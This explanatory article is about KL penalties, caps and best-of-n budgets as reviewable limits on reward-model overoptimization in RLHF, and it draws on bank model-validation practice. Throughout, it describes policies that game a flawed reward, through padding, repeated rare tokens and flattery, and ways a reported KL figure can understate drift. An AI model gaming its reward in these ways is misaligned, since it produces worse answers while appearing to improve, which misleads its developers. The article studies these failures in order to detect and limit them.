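# KL penalties and optimization budgets as reviewable limits on proxy optimization

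## What is proxy optimization, and why limit it?

Proxy optimization means improving a system by a score that stands in for what people actually want. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, undergo a good deal of it late in training. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers build a score that roughly tracks helpfulness and adjust the model to raise it. If they take this far enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Developers therefore often limit the process by penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, capping the drift, or stopping training early. A developer who relies on such a limit for safety is making an assumption about what it prevents, which others can test.

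### Training against a score

The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. **Fix a reference model.** Developers start from a language model that can already predict text and, usually, follow instructions. They freeze one copy, the reference model, and set another copy aside for further training. That second copy is the policy. Both are probability distributions: given a prompt, each assigns a probability to every possible response.
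2. **Collect human comparisons.** People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one.
3. **Fit a reward model.** This is a separate model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers fit it so that the response people preferred gets the higher number. In the usual set-up the gap between two scores fixes a predicted preference: a lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would pick the higher-scoring response.
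4. **Train the policy against the reward model.** The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle repeats many times, and no human reads most of what the policy produces along the way.

The proxy reward is the score a reward model gives a response, while the true reward is the quality people want. The reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward, so it is positive wherever the reward model overrates a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's introductory book on the method, describes the proxy reward as at best correlated with how well the finished chatbot performs, even when developers have trained the reward model about as well as current tools allow. One reason is that the people who compare responses work in a controlled setting, and their choices have to stand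 in for those of actual users.

Overoptimization is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, with which it is easily confused. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and scores badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy scores well even on new examples under the reward model, but the reward model is a flawed measure of true reward.

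Economists encountered this problem long before AI developers did. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in a shorter form, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

For example, suppose people comparing responses tend to prefer the longer one because longer answers often contain more information. The reward model, fitted to their choices, gives extra points for length. Now suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short correct answer and the same answer padded with repetition. The numbers below are invented.

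| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Reward error | Reference probability | Policy probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Padded | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Training has moved the policy toward padding. Average proxy reward rose from 1.10 to 1.25, so a developer watching the training run would see steady progress, but average true reward fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

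Similar failures occur in real models. Lambert mentions verbose, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and policies that repeat rare tokens (words or word fragments) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Another failure is flattery, as when an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it encouraged a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. Preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive can reinforce this behavior.

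Repairing the reward model is sensible for a known fault like length, but somebody has to notice the fault first. A reward model can go wrong because it fits the comparisons poorly or because it had too few of them, and the policy's own training adds further error. According to Lambert, which of these produces which bad behavior is still an open question. A limit on optimization, if it works, restrains the policy's use of errors that nobody has found yet.

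### KL divergence

To limit drift, developers need a measure of it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. For a single prompt, with $\pi(y)$ the policy's probability of response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To compute the KL divergence, we take the log of how many times more probable each response has become, then average these logs over the responses the policy now gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is 0 if the policy has not moved, because every ratio is then 1 and every log is 0.

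For the answer-length example the sum has two terms:

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 \text{ nats}.$$

If training had continued until the policy always gave the padded answer, the divergence would be ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. This is the maximum in this example, because the padded answer started with a probability of 0.2 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

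The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them changes the divergence in the example only slightly, from 0.223 to 0.193 nats, but can change it drastically in other cases. In the order used here, the divergence is infinite if the policy ever gives a response to which the reference model assigned zero probability, but it stays finite if the policy drops one of the reference model's responses altogether.

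A policy has to move 13.8 nats from the reference model to always give a response that the reference model gave one time in a million. It has to move only about 0.08 nats to give that response one time in a hundred, which is less than in the padding example, even though the response is now ten thousand times as common. The divergence stays low because it is an average over everything the policy does, and ninety-nine in every hundred responses are nearly unchanged.

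Developers can limit optimization of the proxy by penalizing this quantity, capping it, or stopping training at a fixed point. In best-of-n sampling, where they draw n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, they can limit it by keeping n small.

### The validator

Even if a developer truthfully reports "we stayed within 10 nats," someone still needs to ask why 10 nats should be safe. Banks employ model validators to ask this kind of question about the models behind their lending and risk decisions. These reviewers are independent of the developers and test whether a model's design and assumptions hold up.

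The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is the current statement of good practice in the United States. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, which had been the field's standard guidance since 2011. The regulators divide validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

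For a bank's model that predicts which borrowers will default, outcomes analysis compares the predictions with actual defaults. Monitoring repeats such checks as customers and markets change. Conceptual soundness concerns why the model should work. Perhaps its designers fitted it to data from five years of low unemployment and assumed the pattern would hold in a recession. A validator wants to know what evidence they had for that assumption beyond the model's good record in those five years. Under SR 26-2, reviewing conceptual soundness means assessing and documenting the model's design, including key modeling choices, assumptions, judgment calls and data selection, along with how the developers built and tested the model.

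The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators also describe "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find flaws, independence to report them, and standing in the organization to get changes made. They put more weight on the rigor of the review than on the reviewer's position in the organization. They acknowledge that material risk can remain after a rigorous validation.

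A KL limit fits this scheme fairly well. The size of the limit is a key modeling choice, and using it assumes that a model that stays under the limit remains acceptable. A validator could reasonably ask for written evidence supporting both the choice and the assumption.

SR 26-2 does not require any of this, though. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", which rules out language models and the systems that act through them. A reward model arguably fits the guidance's definition of a model better than the policy does, because it turns text into a numerical estimate, but that point is too weak to rely on much. The guidance is also not enforceable for the models it does cover. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though regulators can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management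 of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The regulators planned to return to the subject of AI. In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" to gather public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA, still listed the request as planned on 9 July. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

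The OCC has meanwhile acted on its own. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) to bank examiners, a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence" under a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers other systems, and suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. The framework is no more binding than SR 26-2. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new expectations for banks and treats certain principles of model risk management as possibly "instructive" for generative and agentic systems.

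A validator who reviews a KL limit borrows a method from banking, though no rule requires it. The review may also be difficult in practice, because a bank that buys a language model may never see how far the supplier's training moved it from its starting point. Under SR 26-2, the principles of validation apply to vendor models in general, even when the supplier withholds code, data or methodology.

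### The argument for a limit

Spelled out so that a validator could attack it piece by piece, the case for relying on a KL limit goes like this.

**Premise 1:** The reported figure measures how far the policy moved from the reference model.

**Premise 2:** A policy that close to the reference model cannot gain much from reward errors.

**Premise 3:** The reference model is acceptable, and so are policies near it.

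**Premise 4:** The ceiling lies where gains in proxy reward still bring gains in true reward.

**Conclusion:** The trained model is no worse than the reference model by more than a stated margin.

A little bookkeeping shows where the margin comes from. Proxy reward is true reward plus reward error, for every response, so the same holds for averages:

change in true reward = change in proxy reward − change in reward error.

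In the answer-length example, average proxy reward rose by 0.15 and average reward error rose by 0.21 (from 0.14 to 0.35), so true reward fell by 0.06. The developer sees the rise in proxy reward but can't directly see the rise in error. According to Premise 2, the rise in error cannot exceed some bound within a given number of nats. If that bound is 0.3 and proxy reward did not fall, then true reward fell by at most 0.3.

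The whole calculation depends on having the right number of nats, which is why it needs Premise 1. That premise is not trivial, because developers usually report an average over many prompts. Suppose the policy has switched entirely to padding on one prompt in a hundred and has not changed on the other ninety-nine. The average divergence is then 0.016 nats, and a reader would not guess from that figure that the policy had moved as far as it could on one prompt.

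Premise 2 depends mainly on how wrong the reward model can be about rare responses. A KL limit restricts how much more often the policy can give these responses, but not how large the reward model's errors on them are. A small shift in probability toward them gains little if the errors are all modest, but it might gain a lot if a few are enormous.

Premise 3 turns a comparison with the reference model into a claim about safety. A policy that is "not much worse than the reference model" can still be unsafe if the reference model already gives dangerous advice. The second half of the premise, that nearby policies are also acceptable, needs its own support. A response's probability can rise from one in a million to one in a hundred with a KL divergence of just 0.08 nats, and for some responses one in a hundred is far too often.

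Premises 2 and 4 could each keep true reward from falling far, but they rest on different evidence. Premise 2's bound on reward errors is meant to hold for any policy within the budget, however it was trained. Premise 4's ceiling is set from measured curves, which in experiments often show true reward rising at first and then falling, and each curve is specific to the policy and reward model that produced it. In the padding example, no ceiling above zero would satisfy Premise 4, because true reward drops from the first step. The developer might still prove that the damage is small, but would have no reason to train at all.

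The developer has to state the margin in the conclusion as a number before training, or any result could pass. The number also needs translating, because a reward model's points have no meaning outside the model. If true reward is on the same scale as the scores in step 3, and the trained model's answer falls 0.3 short of the reference model's, people would prefer the reference model's answer about 57% of the time. A validator can ask whether that rate is tolerable for the intended use.

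## How are the limits set and measured?

According to Premise 1, the reported figure measures how far the policy moved from the reference model. Developers rarely set that distance directly. They choose a penalty coefficient, a number of training steps or a number of samples, and the distance results from that choice. A reviewer has to check how the chosen setting translates into a distance in nats and how that distance was measured.

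### The penalized objective and its solution

With a KL penalty, training maximizes average proxy reward minus a charge for drift. For a single prompt, with $r(y)$ the proxy reward of response $y$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient β sets the minimum proxy reward that each additional nat of drift must add to be worthwhile. At β = 0.1, that minimum is 0.1 points.

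The best policy has an exact formula, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which leaves the average log ratio of $\pi(y)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Those weights don't sum to 1, so we divide them by their total, $Z$. The expression is now the KL divergence of π from the rescaled weights, minus $\ln Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, the solution is

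$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A response's new probability is its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A response that the reference model never gives stays at zero, however high its reward.

In the answer-length example, the reference model pads one answer in five and the padded answer scores half a point more. The formula then gives:

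| β | Probability of padding | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.15 | 0.024 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| near 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.61 |

The policy that pads half the time is what training would produce at β = 0.36.

### From a penalty to a cap

A developer with a KL budget instead maximizes proxy reward among policies no more than K nats from the reference model. The two versions have the same solutions. Suppose the penalized optimum for some β is exactly K nats from the reference model. Any other policy within K nats has a penalty no larger than the optimum's. If such a policy also had a higher proxy reward, it would score higher than the optimum on the penalized objective, which is impossible. So the penalized optimum is also the best policy under a cap of K.

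Lowering β moves the optimal policy further from the reference policy, so we can also choose the cap K first and then find the matching β. This works until the policy always gives the top-scoring response, which happens at 1.61 nats in the example. Loosening the cap beyond that point changes nothing.

With many prompts, a single β corresponds to a cap on the average divergence, and the policy diverges most on the prompts where doing so increases proxy reward the most. Capping the divergence on each prompt separately would need a separate β for each.

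The match between β and K also assumes that training reaches the optimum. In an early paper on training language models this way, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. If every run had reached the optimum for the same reward, the divergences would have been the same. A developer who reports only β therefore gives a loose indication of the intended KL divergence, without reporting the divergence the run reached.

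### Why β alone tells a reviewer little

The solution depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so multiplying both β and every score by ten gives the same policy. In the example, a β of 0.36 gives the same policy as a β of 3.6 with scores of 10 and 15. A reported β is therefore uninformative unless we also know how large the scores are. Ziegler and colleagues handled this by normalizing the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses, which at least expresses β in standard deviations of the score.

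Some training methods, such as the widely used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rescale rewards during training. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of four responses whose rewards differ by 0.00002. After normalization, the rewards become plus or minus 0.87. The KL penalty is not scaled up to match, so on such a prompt β barely restrains the policy from optimizing for a negligible difference.

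A more general reason to distrust β on its own is that, whatever value a developer picks, some reward function would move the policy as far as we like within the reference model's range of responses. This follows because any policy π is the optimum for the reward $\beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, plus any constant for each prompt, a fact used in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026).

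A reviewer also can't calculate β from the models alone. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains one model on the shift between another model's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. At the optimum, that shift equals the reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt, so a reviewer can't determine the reward or β separately from the checkpoints. A reviewer can still use them to measure the KL divergence, which is more useful than β.

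β becomes informative together with the gain in proxy reward, measured in the same points. At the exact optimum, the log ratio of policy to reference probability is $r(y)/\beta - \ln Z$. Averaging this over the policy's responses, and subtracting its average over the reference model's responses, gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\beta) = \frac{\text{gain in average proxy reward}}{\beta}.$$

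In the example the gain is 0.15 and β is 0.36, so the right side is 0.416. The left side is the sum of the two directions of KL divergence, 0.223 + 0.193. Neither can be negative, so the drift cannot exceed the gain divided by β. This bound also holds for a policy that is not optimal, provided it does at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective. A run with β = 0.05 and a gain of 2 points should have drifted at most 40 nats, which is a weak bound but a useful check. If the measured drift is 60 nats, either the policy does worse than the reference model on the penalized objective, or there is a mistake in β, the penalty code or the measurement.

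### Steering β toward a target

To make their runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues let β vary during some of them, so that the KL divergence would settle near a chosen target. With $D$ the current divergence and $T$ the target, their controller first computes the relative error

$$e = \frac{D - T}{T}$$

and clips it, so that anything above 0.2 counts as 0.2 and anything below −0.2 counts as −0.2. It then multiplies β by $1 + e/10$.

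In one experiment, where a small model learned to continue text in a positive tone, the target was 8 nats. At 12 nats, the relative error would be 0.5, the controller would clip it to 0.2, and β would rise by 2%. At 7.6 nats, β would fall by 0.5%. Since β never changes by more than 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates, and the KL divergence can rise well above the target in the meantime.

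The policy can therefore exceed its KL target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) gives an example from a run of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, with an adaptive controller and a starting β of 0.05. Reward began to drop partway through the run. By then, the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

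*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used an adaptive controller, but added a ceiling by discarding any run that finished with a KL divergence above 20, because in the researchers' experience larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The rule is crude and rests on one team's experience, but an outsider could check whether they followed it.

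Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk from a course on training language models, that developers have since moved away from controllers and back to a small fixed β or no penalty at all. In recent runs, then, the developer usually observes the final KL divergence rather than choosing it.

### Limiting steps or samples

Early stopping limits the number of training steps. A reviewer can audit a step count easily, but it is a poor substitute for measuring KL divergence in nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that exceeds its step limit by 10% would therefore overshoot the corresponding KL divergence by about 21%, and doubling the steps would quadruple the divergence. How far each step moves the model depends on the learning rate and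 other settings, so a step limit from one run is of little use for another with different settings.

Best-of-n sampling involves no training, and for it the distance has a formula. Rank the reference model's possible responses by proxy reward, and let $q$ be the fraction of its output that scores at or below a given response. The best of n draws falls at or below $q$ with probability $q^n$, so it is $nq^{n-1}$ times as likely as a single draw to land there. The KL divergence is the average log of that factor, $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln q]$. For the best of n draws, $\ln q$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

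$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling comes to 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. The number of samples needed rises steeply as the divergence grows, which limits best-of-n in practice, since few developers would draw 60,000 responses to answer one question.

For years, researchers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that $q$ varies smoothly, as it would if every response were extremely rare. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most make the better response certain, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows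 without limit as n increases. The formula also overestimates the divergence in the answer-length example. At n = 16, the policy pads 97% of the time and its KL divergence from the original model is 1.44 nats, while the formula gives 1.83.

The size of the error depends on how often the reference model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no single response has a probability above δ. At n = 16, with no response more likely than one in ten thousand, the overshoot is under 0.05 nats. Essays and long chat answers should easily meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers won't. For cases that don't meet it, they propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability for the selected response and never exceeds the formula's value.

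An upper bound is a cautious way to check that a system stayed within budget, but using one to choose the budget can make the limit too loose. Suppose true reward peaks at n = 16, where the policy has moved 1.44 nats but the upper bound is 1.83. A budget of 1.83 nats would let the next system move past the peak.

### What the reported number measures

A trained policy has no such formula, and summing over every possible response is infeasible, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. They generate responses with the policy, compute the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each token, and average the differences.

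**Tokens or responses.** A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the divergence per response is roughly the divergence per token times the length. In the 8-nat experiment, the policy wrote only 24 tokens per response, so 8 nats came to a third of a nat per token. At that rate, the divergence for a 1,000-token answer would be 333 nats. Even 0.01 nats per token, which seems small, adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Premise 2 depends on the per-response figure because the reward model scores whole responses. The count should also include only tokens that the policy wrote, since including the prompt or blank padding lowers a per-token average.

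The three estimators of KL divergence in common use come from a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), which compares them on two normal distributions with equal variance. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled response $y$. Spread means the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate, as a multiple of the true divergence.

| Estimator | Formula | True KL 0.005: bias, spread | True KL 0.5: bias, spread |
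|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\ln u$ | none, 20 | none, 2 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\ln u)^2$ | 0.2%, 1.42 | 25%, 1.73 |
| k3 | $u - 1 - \ln u$ | none, 1.42 | none, 1.7 |

When the true KL divergence is 0.005 nats, the k1 estimator needs about 40,000 samples to bring its standard error down to a tenth of that, while k3 needs about 200. At 0.5 nats, k1 needs about 400 and k3 about 290. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, and k3 became popular.

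k1 can be more accurate than k3 when the policy is much narrower than the reference model. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a bell curve a fifth as wide as the reference curve, where the true divergence is 1.134 nats, and repeated this four times. The k1 estimate was 1.13 every time, while the k3 estimates were 0.81, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.98. The ratio $u$ averages exactly 1 in theory, but much of that average comes from very rare samples that are far more probable under the reference model than under the policy. Most of these samples don't appear in 10,000 draws, so k3 comes out too low.

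A validator should worry more that the lowest estimate also had the smallest spread. Its standard error was about 0.015, so a developer could have reported 0.66 nats with a tight confidence interval and been wrong by about thirty standard errors. The KL estimate for a policy that no longer gives most of its reference model's responses can be wrong in the same way as the estimate for the narrow curve.

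Lambert notes that a very large KL divergence in a training log usually means a bug. An estimate that is too small is harder to notice. In the earlier example, one response rose from one in a million to one in a hundred for 0.08 nats, and all the others became slightly less likely. A reviewer who draws 100 responses from that policy has a 37% chance of never seeing the response that rose. In that case k1 gives −0.01 and k3 gives 0.00005, so the policy appears not to have moved. The negative k1 value is at least a warning, since a true divergence is never below zero. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* identifies the same weakness in the simple estimator and offers a replacement based on Rao–Blackwellization, which substitutes exact averages for part of the sampling.

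No practical number of samples will reliably catch a response that the policy gives one time in ten million. For dangerous responses that a reviewer can write down in advance, a better method is to score the text under both models and compare the probabilities.

A training log may contain several quantities called KL. PPO implicitly penalizes divergence between the current policy and a recent version of itself, and this divergence stays small however far the policy has moved from the reference model. Research on forgetting often measures KL in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's responses instead of the trained policy's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift this way and found that it predicts how much a model forgets its earlier tasks ($R^2 = 0.96$), as Lambert reports. For the one-in-a-million response above, this direction gives 0.01 nats instead of 0.08.

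The samples must also come from the policy being tested. PyTorch warns in the documentation for its k3 function that if the tokens come from any other source, the result estimates neither direction of KL divergence. Using logged samples can break this condition unintentionally, because many training systems reuse responses from a slightly older policy.

The measured KL divergence also depends on the choice of prompts. Developers typically average it over the prompts used in training, which can hide large changes on a few of them and gives no information about other prompts. For example, a developer who trains a model on mathematics problems and measures drift only on those problems doesn't know how much its answers to medical questions have changed.

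### When the penalty is not in force

The same three formulas appear in the training code, where one that measures KL well can be poor at limiting it. Liu and colleagues distinguish subtracting k1 from the reward, which implements the penalty correctly, from adding k1 to the training loss as a separate term, which has no effect on average. In the second case, the code differentiates $\ln \pi(y) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ on sampled responses. The reference term drops out because it does not depend on the policy's parameters, and the gradient of the remaining term averages to zero.

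In a test on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the average score on mathematics benchmarks was 41.4% without a penalty. With β = 0.5, it was 41.8% with k1 in the loss and 29.6% with k2 in the loss, which, unlike k1, implements the penalty correctly on fresh samples. Both penalized runs had the same β in their configuration files, so a reviewer could not have told them apart by β alone.

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which gives a weaker restraint than the correct penalty. The correct penalty pushes back on an overused response with a force of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while k3's force is $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which never exceeds 1. The shortfall is therefore largest for the responses whose probability has grown most. For a response that has become ten thousand times as common, the forces are 9.2 and 0.9999.

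### Resetting the reference model

Some developers replace the reference model during training with the current policy and carry on. One motive is to stop the penalty from swamping the reward late in a run. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where this leads if each stage trains to its optimum. The first stage gives

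$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The second starts from $\pi_1$ and multiplies by the same factor again, so

$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}.$$

After k stages the exponent is $kr(y)/\beta$, or $r(y)/(\beta/k)$. The policy has arrived where a single run with a penalty of β/k would have taken it. (The two routes can still differ in true reward, as their experiments found.)

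After ten such stages on the answer-length example with β = 1, the policy pads 97% of the time and is 1.45 nats from the original. No stage moves the policy more than 0.032 nats from that stage's own reference model, so no stage would exceed a budget of 0.05 nats. A reviewer who added up the ten stage figures would get only 0.19 nats.

The sum falls short because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when the distributions are close. Ten small steps in the same direction cover ten times the distance of one step, so their combined divergence is about a hundred times as large. The same could happen across product versions if each release served as the reference model for the next. Measuring the final policy against the original model fixes this with little effort, provided that somebody kept the original.

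### Equal KL, unequal optimization

Even an accurately reported divergence shows only how far a policy has moved from the reference model, not in which direction. In the answer-length example, a policy that pads half its answers has a divergence of 0.223 nats. A policy that never pads has the same divergence, because making the short answer certain gives ln(1/0.8), or 0.223. Yet the policy that pads half its answers gains 0.15 points of proxy reward and loses 0.06 of true reward, while the one that never pads loses 0.1 points of proxy reward and gains 0.04 of true reward.

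Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods, though it gave clean trends within a single method. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. They argue that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while each reinforcement learning step builds on the last. Some changes to a policy also raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behavior greatly while adding very few nats.

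Best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike in the experiments, though not identical, when optimization was measured by the gain in proxy reward rather than in nats. A ceiling in nats taken from best-of-n curves could therefore be badly wrong for a policy trained with PPO, and the proxy gain is the first thing to compare.

### What must accompany a KL figure

Premise 1 can hold for a figure that somebody measured on the finished policy, against the original reference model. A setting in a configuration file does not establish it. Before reviewing the figure, a validator needs the following:

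- **Both models**, or at least the ability to score text under both, with the sampling temperature used for each. The validator also needs a record of every reset of the reference model.
- **The direction and the unit.** Policy first, in nats per response, with the average response length.
- **The prompts**: where they came from, how many there were, and how the divergence varied among them.
- **The estimator**, the number of samples and the standard error, with confirmation that the samples came from the finished policy. If the developer used k3, the k1 value on the same samples should appear beside it.
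- **The status of the number.** It may be a ceiling fixed before training, a controller's target, or just where the run ended up.
- **The optimization method** and its settings, including any best-of-n selection on top of the trained policy. For best-of-n, the developer should state n and whether the nats come from the formula.
- **β, if there was one**, with the scale of the reward, any normalization during training, and the lines of code that apply the penalty.
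- **The gain in average proxy reward** over the reference model, in the same points as β.

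## What happens to true quality as optimization continues?

Premise 4 sets the limit on optimization where gains in proxy reward still bring gains in true reward. To find where true reward stops rising, researchers have to optimize past that point and measure true reward along the way. In most of their experiments, true reward rose and then fell, but the turning point varied greatly with the reward model, and some runs never reached one.

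### Asking people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the original posters' own. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

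The same team tried best-of-n up to n = 2,048 with several proxies. One was ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the learned reward models, so an optimization limit that suits one proxy may be far too loose for another.

Each point on curves like these takes many labels, because even the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes a check that needs fewer labels. Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check can't detect errors that both halves share.

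### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

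They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty, because the gap between proxy and gold reward had been larger in runs with one. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled them so that one point of gold reward equaled one standard deviation.

Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the curves:

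$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient of the same name. To find the peaks, we set the slopes to zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

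For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as best-of-n's maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With invented coefficients:

| Method | α | β | Peak d | KL at peak (nats) | Gold reward at peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone (nats) |
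|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.60 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 | 148 |

Best-of-n would reach its peak at about n = 150 in this example.

The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β. If the developer estimated β as 0.18 instead of 0.2, the formula would put the peak at 35 nats instead of 20. For best-of-n, the same 10% error would move the peak only from 4 nats to 4.9. The reinforcement learning curve is flat near the top, so training to 35 nats would lower the gold reward from 0.90 to 0.85, though this reward measures only average quality.

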